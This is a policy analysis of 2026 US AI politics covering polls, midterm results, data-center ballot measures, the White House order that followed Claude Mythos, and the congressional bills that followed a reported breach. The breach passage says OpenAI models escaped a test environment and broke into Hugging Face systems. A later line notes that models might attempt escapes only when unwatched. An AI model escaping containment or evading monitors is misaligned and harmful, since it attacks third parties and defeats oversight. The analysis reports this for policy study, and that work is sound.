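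A forced choice like Change Research's cannot show how much the mention of China mattered, because nobody knows what the same voters would have said without it. A survey experiment can measure that effect by giving each respondent one of two wordings at random. Random assignment should make the two groups alike on average in age, party and everything else, including traits the pollster did not measure. If their answers differ by more than sampling error allows, the wording caused the difference.

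Suppose a pollster asked 500 people whether the government should test frontier models before release, and asked another 500 the same question with the words "even if this helps China catch up" added. If support were 80% in the first group and 65% in the second, the China clause would have lowered support by about 15 points. The margin of error on that difference would be roughly six points, so the effect would be real but its size uncertain. Comparing two ordinary polls is a less reliable way to measure the effect of wording, because they may also differ in date, sample and question order.

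The 2026 polls that tested different framings were mostly about data centers. In a February Politico poll, views of data center projects swung when the question associated them with Trump (Plautz and Marshall, 2026, *What do people know about data centers?*). The Rainey Center tested several arguments for building data centers. A warning that China would otherwise build them and could access Americans' photos and passwords scored 24%, while the claim that AI will keep America the leading superpower scored 30%. The Rainey Center also told voters that Trump had announced a pledge under which technology companies would generate their own power, and 56% supported it, including 65% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats. To separate support for the pledge from support for Trump, a pollster would have to give half the sample the same text without his name.

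Questions about "giving up the lead" also assume that respondents think the United States has one. Pew Research Center (2026) found that in June 2026, 36% of adults thought China was already more advanced in AI than the United States, and only 12% thought the United States was ahead. Respondents who think the lead is already gone give up nothing by choosing stricter rules. The polls show that support remains when a question mentions China, but no one has yet run the experiment on frontier testing that would show how much support is lost.

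### The November result and the exit poll

*The Receipts* (Xu, Tang and Smedley, 2026) described the Democrats' new majority in Congress as the biggest in half a century. Lau and colleagues reported that the party also took six governorships from Republicans, giving it 30, its first majority since 2011.

In an NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters said AI and data centers were "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Supporters of regulation have cited the combined 56% ever since.

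The question combines two subjects, so it cannot show how many people based their vote on the safety of frontier models. A voter angry about an electricity bill and a voter afraid of AI-designed pathogens would give the same answer. It also measures how important the issue was to respondents but not which side they took, so someone who wanted more data centers could have called it crucial. In the same poll, 76% said they would oppose a new data center in their community, which suggests that many of the 56% were thinking of data centers.

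AI and data centers ranked last of five issues in an exit poll of 79,668 voters, reported in Townhall's *President Trump's 2024 Coalition Just Crumbled. The Exit Poll Numbers Are Stunning* (2026). Corruption was a crucial or major issue for 90% of respondents, the cost of living for 89%, the Iran war for 74% and immigration enforcement for 73%.

Other pollsters ranked AI even lower among voters' priorities. Brent Buchanan, who heads the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote" (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Xu and colleagues asked 3,000 midterm voters for their five most important issues. Inflation led with 60%, followed by jobs (39%) and healthcare (34%), and AI was not among the top issues. In July, Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) found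 that 84% of likely voters named one of four issues, led by threats to democracy and the economy, as their top concern, which left 16% for everything else, including AI.

The 56% and the 1% can both be right, because more than half of voters can call an issue major even if it is the deciding one for very few. The exit poll let people call every issue important, while Cygnal's figure seems to reflect a single main reason. Similarly, 73% called immigration crucial or major in the exit poll, but only 30% put it in their top five in the survey by Xu and colleagues. For corruption, the figures were 90% and 33%.

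### The data center ballot measures

Local voters in ten states decided 41 data center measures on November 3, by Ballotpedia's count, and the side that wanted limits won 40. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for large industrial projects. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) counted 47 measures and 46 wins. Mills reported that voters approved 27 measures restricting or opposing development and rejected 13 that would have helped it, so Crowell & Moring's statement that voters "passed over 40 ballot measures" to restrict data centers is slightly wrong.

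About 260,000 people voted on Lundry's 47 measures, and 73% took the restrictive side. But these voters were a small and unusual part of the national electorate. Gardner (2026), in *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, cautioned that the measures varied and that 21 of them were in Ohio.

The data center ballot measures dealt with land, electricity and local consent. According to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), the most common type capped a facility's power demand, typically at 25 megawatts. Others limited size, paused construction for a period such as 180 days, or gave residents a say in major projects. A vote for such a cap doesn't show whether residents think a developer should publish a safety plan or let the NSA examine its model.

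Ballot wording also seems to have mattered. Lundry found that the restrictive side averaged 76% in the 38 measures that used the words "data center" and 64% in the nine that did not. But the wording was not randomly assigned, as it would be in a survey experiment. Towns that named data centers on the ballot may have been fighting a particular project, so their voters could already have been angrier.

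A national survey of 1,000 adults in August better shows people's reasons. The researchers who ran it reported in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) that 65% opposed data centers in their communities, including 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans. Asked to explain in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry. Some of them may want rules for frontier models, but they are a small part of the opposition.

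Opinion on data centers also moved much faster than opinion on AI. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the public was about evenly split on data centers in September 2025. Pew's measure of general worry about AI has barely changed since 2023. Something about the data centers themselves, such as their effect on utility bills, probably drove most of the shift.

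### The dispute over a mandate

Lau and colleagues wrote that voters "appear to have handed lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy", citing the exit poll. Miller and colleagues reported that Greg Casar called the result an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cited the same exit poll as proof that data centers were a top issue. Lundry, who had built a live tracker of the ballot measures, concluded instead that the election was about affordability, and that data centers were the part of that issue voters could see. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter said it was unclear how strongly AI had affected the congressional results (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #85*). The center campaigns on AI risk and would gain from a mandate, which makes its caution somewhat more credible.

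To give Congress a mandate on frontier models, voters needed a choice between candidates who differed on the subject, and some had to vote on that difference. They barely had such a choice. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored every member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster). The average Republican and the average Democrat scored close together on safety and regulation, and far apart only on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

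Newsweek also found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the time it published were boosters. This means little without the share of boosters among Republicans who won, because if most House Republicans were boosters, most of the losers would be too. A fair test would compare boosters with other Republicans in similar districts.

In the August survey, 48% of people who opposed data centers planned to vote for the local Democrat for the House and 25% for the Republican. The link between opposing data centers and planning to vote Democratic remained after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. This does not prove that data centers changed votes, because people who had already decided to vote Democratic may have adopted their candidate's view of the issue.

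The evidence on frontier models is weaker still. Two of the three candidates best known for state AI laws won their races, but three races are too few to show much. William Lawrence, a Michigan Democrat who won a House seat, campaigned mainly against local data centers but also called for a pause in AI development. As with the exit poll question, nobody can tell which position helped him. Researchers could separate the effects by showing people pairs of imaginary candidates whose positions on testing, data centers and taxes vary at random.

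Voters seem willing to let Congress regulate AI. Midterm voters favored the progressive position on AI by a double-digit margin, according to Navigator Research's *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave* (2026). When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug makers. Members of Congress would probably face little public backlash for supporting compulsory audits, but they may also face little for ignoring AI, because so few people vote on the issue.

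### How opinion could reach federal policy

Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had hard-line stances on data centers in their platforms, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Lawrence, Scott Wiener and Abdul El-Sayed will enter Congress with plans for frontier models as well. Wiener wants independently verified safety standards, with fines for companies that violate them. The three new members can sponsor a bill and press committee chairs to take it up, though they cannot pass it alone.

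Party leaders can also schedule votes on an issue because it helps their side, and polling gives them a clear reason to do so on data centers. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reported that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters, in a poll for the advocacy group Climate Power. On November 9, six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would protect electricity customers from data center costs and change federal permitting. Senators had introduced the bill in September, before the election, but the result may have won it some votes. No frontier safety bill has had a similar vote.

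The evidence is strongest for fear of blame, though it again concerns data centers. Earlier in 2026 the Senate Republicans' campaign committee warned that data centers were an "anchor hanging around" the neck of Jon Husted, the Ohio senator who later lost his seat. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, had wanted his state to be the "epicenter of AI development", but as the backlash grew he said it would stop issuing new data center permits, and he still lost. After the election Josh Hawley became the highest-ranking Republican to support a nationwide moratorium on data centers, according to a Politico report in The Week's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (2026).

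Those politicians could anticipate the anger because residents notice a building site and get an electricity bill every month, whereas few people notice when a model isn't audited. Members of Congress probably won't fear blame over frontier models until something goes wrong and voters can connect it to a company and to a rule that Congress failed to pass.

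## Two before-and-after cases: Claude Mythos and the Hugging Face breach

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from general release because of the model's hacking abilities, and eight weeks later Trump signed an order on advanced AI. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company's systems, and two days later House members introduced two bills on frontier models. The timing suggests that the incidents caused the measures but doesn't prove it.

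Comparing what officials wanted shortly before and shortly after an event can test this up to a point. If little else changed in between, the event probably explains the difference. But in Washington something else has usually changed. A bill introduced two days after an accident may have been drafted a month earlier, and an adviser who opposed a policy may have just left. A short comparison period excludes many of these other causes but misses slow effects, and a long one does the reverse. It helps to check when officials drafted a text, whether its contents fit the event, and what followed a similar event at another time.

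### From Claude Mythos to the June order

On March 20, 2026, the White House was still asking Congress for a minimally burdensome national standard, with no definite duties for frontier developers. Anthropic announced Mythos on April 7, according to Arab News' *White House and Anthropic CEO discuss working together*. Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026) described the model as able to quickly find and exploit flaws, some decades old, in widely used software. Anthropic shared it with the government and a small group of technology companies and financial institutions under a program called Project Glasswing.

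On April 17 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, met White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, although the Pentagon still classed his company as a supply-chain risk. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the Treasury was interested because hackers could use such a model against the financial system, or banks could use it first to strengthen their defenses. The White House said the participants had discussed "shared approaches and protocols" and that it would hold similar talks with other AI companies.

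The administration was already controlling access to Mythos. It reportedly stopped Anthropic from giving the model to more companies. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) called this an ad hoc licensing process for a single model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable, according to tests by OpenAI and the British government, but officials did not give it the same scrutiny.

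On May 4 the New York Times reported that the White House was considering a general system for reviewing new models before release. Officials would check whether the models met safety standards, an approach modeled on Britain's, according to Semafor's *White House reportedly weighs vetting AI models* (2026). Two days later Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, confirmed that an order was under study. According to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026), he said future models that could create vulnerabilities should be "released to the wild after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug".

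Taken literally, Hassett's words described licensing, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a drug off the market until its maker has shown it is safe and effective. No official in Trump's second term had publicly proposed anything so strict for AI before, and Hassett spoke less than seven weeks after the March framework.

The idea did not last long. Wiles wrote on social media that the president was not in the business of "picking winners and losers". David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in late March, argued on television that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within six months anyway. According to Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, Sacks wanted the government to harden American systems instead of constraining American companies. The draft that officials eventually had ready to sign included a clause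 ruling out mandatory licensing.

Agencies were also competing to lead model evaluations. The Commerce Department wanted its testing center, CAISI, to keep that role, and the intelligence agencies wanted it themselves. Görgen reported that CAISI announced new testing agreements with three companies on May 5 and removed the details from its website within days. The draft gave the classified evaluations to the National Security Agency.

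### The canceled signing

Trump planned to sign the order on Thursday, May 21, but called off the ceremony a few hours before it was due to start. Between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, he had spoken with Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). An unnamed source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" and that only "doomers", people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe, wanted the order.

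Sacks had attended briefings on the draft that week and reportedly said he would not oppose it. According to a Politico report that Kahn cited, he then told Trump that voluntary vetting would work as licensing in practice and slow releases, and that a later administration could easily make it mandatory. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* reported that the objectors also found allies in the vice president's office and on the National Economic Council, which Hassett ran.

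The industry was divided over the order. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. Musk's xAI and Zuckerberg's Meta were building competing models, though a voluntary scheme would have placed little burden on them. A technology industry source told Axios they did not see what expertise the Treasury had in software vulnerabilities, and wondered whether giving the US government a model for 90 days would stop a company from sharing it with allied governments for their own tests.

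Wiles, Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, revived the order within days. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that executives at several of the largest AI companies told the administration it could not put off a framework forever, because their models were still getting more powerful. Officials worked through the weekend. On Monday, June 1, they met at the White House, with Sacks on the phone, and Trump approved a shorter version that night. Aides finished the wording on Tuesday morning, and Trump signed it that day.

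The signed order was nearly identical to the May draft, except that it cut the access period from 90 days to 30 (Pompilio, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, 2026). Sacks praised the signed order because it expressly forbade new licensing, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). But the draft he had helped to stop contained the same ban (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). The shorter period did not address Sacks's other worry, that a future president might make access mandatory.

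These accounts of the private arguments depend heavily on unnamed sources, who had reasons to make their own side look sensible. The texts and dates are more reliable. They show that officials dropped pre-release approval while drafting the order, and that the access period became two months shorter after the calls to Trump.

The order's contents also suggest that Mythos was its main cause. Its tests for frontier models cover only cyber capabilities, which were the reason Mythos caused alarm. Bessent had been leading much of the administration's response to Mythos, which would explain the Treasury's large role in the order. If the order had come mainly from general public unease about AI, it would probably have dealt more with jobs or children.

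Mythos seems to have persuaded officials to act, but a few people who could telephone the president had a large influence on how far they went. The same was true ten days after the signing, when the Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5. *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) attributed that decision partly to a call from Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive.

### The Hugging Face breach and the response in Congress

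In July, OpenAI ran an internal test of its models' hacking ability. GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model got out of the isolated test environment and broke into systems that Hugging Face used to run its service, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. Hugging Face reported the attack, and OpenAI published its own account five days later, on July 21.

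| Date in 2026 | Action in Congress | Connection with the breach |
|---|---|---|
| July 23 | Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | The sponsors cite it, but the text is older |
| July 23 | Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act | The bill develops a draft from June 4 |
| Late July | Maria Cantwell tells a Senate hearing that federal experts should lead the testing of frontier models | She spoke the week after OpenAI's disclosure |
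| August 6 | Lieu calls for his bill to pass by the end of the year | He cites continuing hacks by AI agents |
| September | Josh Hawley opens a Senate inquiry | The inquiry is about the breach |
| September 15 | Ten House members ask their leaders to take up AI oversight | They cite OpenAI's delay in discovering what its model had done |

The sponsors of both House bills had probably begun work before OpenAI's disclosure on July 21. The House print of the Kill Switch Act on Lieu's website is dated July 13, eight days earlier. The section-by-section summary of the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Trahan's office has July 21 in its file name and already describes the emergency orders, which the sponsors are very unlikely to have added in a day. The Commerce Department's suspension of Fable in June is a more plausible influence, since the FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way to restrict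 a model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

In Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the sponsors of the Kill Switch Act cite both the breach and the Fable suspension, and complain that the Commerce Department had to use an export law "awkwardly" to shut the models down. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) also mentions the two events together, and reports that lawmakers had not agreed on a federal framework.

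The breach more likely affected the timing of the bills and the attention they received. By August 6 Lieu could also point to incidents at Anthropic and Meta, and he told CNBC that Congress had to get his bill "across the finish line this year" (*AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Hawley had already proposed licensing in 2023 and mandatory testing in 2025, so his inquiry does not show a change of mind.

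Texts that members wrote later are better evidence of the breach's influence. Cantwell's October 7 framework called for standards on agents that escape a test environment, which closely resembles what happened in July. This evidence is limited, though, because some members had considered testing risks before the breach. An amendment by Bob Latta in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), dated June 18, defined AI security risks to include those arising during training, testing and evaluation.

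### Would the two bills have covered the breach?

The two bills would have treated the breach very differently if they had been law in July, with their regulations finished and assessors licensed, and if both models had been above the bills' computing thresholds. OpenAI would almost certainly have been in the FRONTIER Act's highest tier.

| Question | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
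| Must OpenAI report the breach to the government? | Probably not | Probably, within 72 hours |
| Must it already have reported on risks from internal use? | No | Yes, normally every three months |
| Must it be able to turn the models off? | Yes for the systems it sells, unclear for the unreleased model | No |
| Can the government order a shutdown? | Probably not | Only if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk |
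| Can the government investigate? | Yes, with subpoenas | Yes, by ordering an outside assessment |
| Must OpenAI warn Hugging Face? | No | No |

The Kill Switch Act's duty to report and its shutdown power both exclude incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so Tom's Hardware concluded that a breach identical to the Hugging Face one would not appear to trigger the shutdown power. Lieu's office still said that the bill "addresses the problems" caused by the breach. The July 13 date may explain the mismatch, since the drafters did not yet know that a test could cause such a breach.

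The government could respond that, for legal purposes, the test ended when the agents got out. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and agents inside another company's systems have left that environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could say that its evaluation was still going on. Lieu and Moran could settle the question by limiting the exclusion to tests whose effects stay inside the test environment.

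It is also unclear whether the bill would cover the two models. Its $500 million revenue test uses the previous calendar year. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in 2026, so neither it nor the unreleased model had any revenue in 2025. OpenAI would probably still qualify as a covered entity because of an older system. The bill would then require the company to be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity", and a court could read that phrase to include every large model OpenAI had built or only those it sold.

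Even a working off switch might not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI did not know at the time that its model was responsible. The bill does not separately require monitoring models closely enough to know when to turn them off.

The House text of the FRONTIER Act lists the incidents that a developer must report. It makes an exception for deception in a test designed to provoke it, but none for "loss of control". The drafters therefore knew how to exclude tests and did not do so here. *Congress moves at tech pace* takes this to mean that a developer would have to file a federal report within 72 hours if any model broke out of its test environment. That is the most natural reading, but the bill does not define "loss of control", so a company could argue that it never lost control of a model it could have switched off at any moment.

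The report would have to state whether the incident involved internal use of a model, so the requirement would have applied even though OpenAI had not released one of the two models. OpenAI's regular summaries of risks from internal use might also have mentioned the unreleased model before the test. The bill's transparency report would have been less useful, because a company has to publish one only when it deploys a model.

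An emergency order would have been harder to justify, because the known harm at Hugging Face was far below the bill's threshold for catastrophic risk. The Secretary of Commerce could still have argued that a model that had attacked one company without human direction might attack a hospital or a power company next. A court might accept that argument if the model was still running without better controls, but it would be much weaker once OpenAI had contained the model.

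*Congress moves at tech pace* criticizes the bill for giving the government no power to investigate, and contrasts it with aviation, where one office collects confidential reports and the National Transportation Safety Board can use subpoenas to investigate crashes. The criticism is partly right, because the bill does not give the new Under Secretary subpoena power. But it would let that official order a very large developer to undergo an extra assessment after a critical safety incident. The assessor could examine records and systems, and the Under Secretary could then ask for the unredacted report and supporting material. For OpenAI, this would come fairly close to an investigation, but smaller developers would not be subject to it.

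A voluntary or temporary body is a poor substitute. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major hacks, was created by executive order and had no subpoena power. The administration dissolved it in January 2025 while it was investigating the hacking of telephone companies, so it could not examine the Hugging Face breach.

Compulsory reporting could also have an unwelcome effect. The essay points out that training can stop models from attempting escapes, or it can leave them attempting escapes only when nobody is watching. The government would receive fewer reports either way. The deadlines in both bills also start only when the company learns of the incident, so a company that monitors its models poorly would have longer to report than one that monitors them well.

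Neither bill would have required OpenAI to tell Hugging Face whose agents had attacked it. Reports under the FRONTIER Act go confidentially to the government, and the Kill Switch Act requires notice to a system's users and operators only after a government order. In August, OpenAI asked California to create a duty to notify the victim, and Congress could add one to either bill with little added burden.

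### An alarming incident with the opposite result

Serious incidents do not always lead politicians toward stricter rules. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude to carry out most of an espionage campaign against about 30 organizations, succeeding in a few cases. Anthropic believed the Chinese government was behind the campaign. This was an actual attack, whereas in April 2026 Mythos was dangerous mainly because of what someone might do with it.

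About four weeks after Anthropic's report on the espionage campaign, Trump signed his order against state AI laws. It followed a failed attempt to override those laws through the defense bill, and the campaign almost certainly did not cause the order. But the campaign did not stop him from signing it either, and no federal testing program followed that winter.

Differences between the two incidents help explain the responses. An attack by Chinese hackers fit the administration's existing view that the danger came from abroad, and officials could respond by improving defenses. Anthropic had already blocked the accounts involved, so the government had no immediate decision to make. In the later case, Anthropic was holding back Mythos, a product that banks and government agencies wanted to use. Someone had to decide who would get access, and the company wanted officials involved.

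The White House had also softened toward state regulation by May 2026. Semafor reported that the White House had given OpenAI permission to seek state AI rules, despite the December order. Because the administration's position had changed in the months between the two responses, the difference between them is harder to attribute to the incidents alone.

### Sacks's departure, the election and earlier drafts

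The most important of those changes was Sacks's departure. He left his post in late March and Anthropic announced Mythos on April 7, so comparing White House policy in February and May cannot separate the effects of the two events. With Sacks gone, Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross had more freedom to write their own AI policy. If he had still been Trump's AI adviser in April, they might never have produced a draft.

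But Sacks kept much of his influence, as the canceled signing showed. He could delay and weaken the order from outside the White House, but the others could still get it signed over his resistance. Most likely, Mythos gave officials a reason to write an order, and Sacks's departure removed the person best placed to prevent it. Internal drafts from before he left could test this. If officials were already planning in March to review models, Mythos mattered less than it seems.

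The November election is a weaker explanation for the June order. Its date was already known, so it cannot explain why the White House turned to testing in April rather than January. The election may have made officials more willing to act once they had a reason. Still, Trump canceled the signing in the same week that more than 60 of his supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, urged him to test and approve powerful models before release. Kahn also reported a poll for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, in which 87% of Republican voters wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security.

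The White House also had a legislative motive. The Daily Signal's *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (2026) reported that new orders could help win votes in Congress for the administration's national framework. Members who refused to override state laws while the federal government did nothing might have been more willing if it was at least testing models. The White House could have had this motive without Mythos, but Mythos made testing much easier to defend to Republicans.

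The main alternative explanation for the activity in Congress is that members were already working on AI bills. Mitt Romney's 2024 bill and the 2025 bill from Hawley and Blumenthal came before both incidents. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft was 269 pages and appeared just over eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, so they had probably started it before the announcement.

The later support for the Kill Switch Act is also hard to attribute to the breach alone. Most of the bill's early cosponsors signed on in October, more than two months after OpenAI's disclosure. Congressional recesses explain part of the delay, but OpenAI's training pause, the White House Accord and the approaching election may also have influenced the cosponsors.
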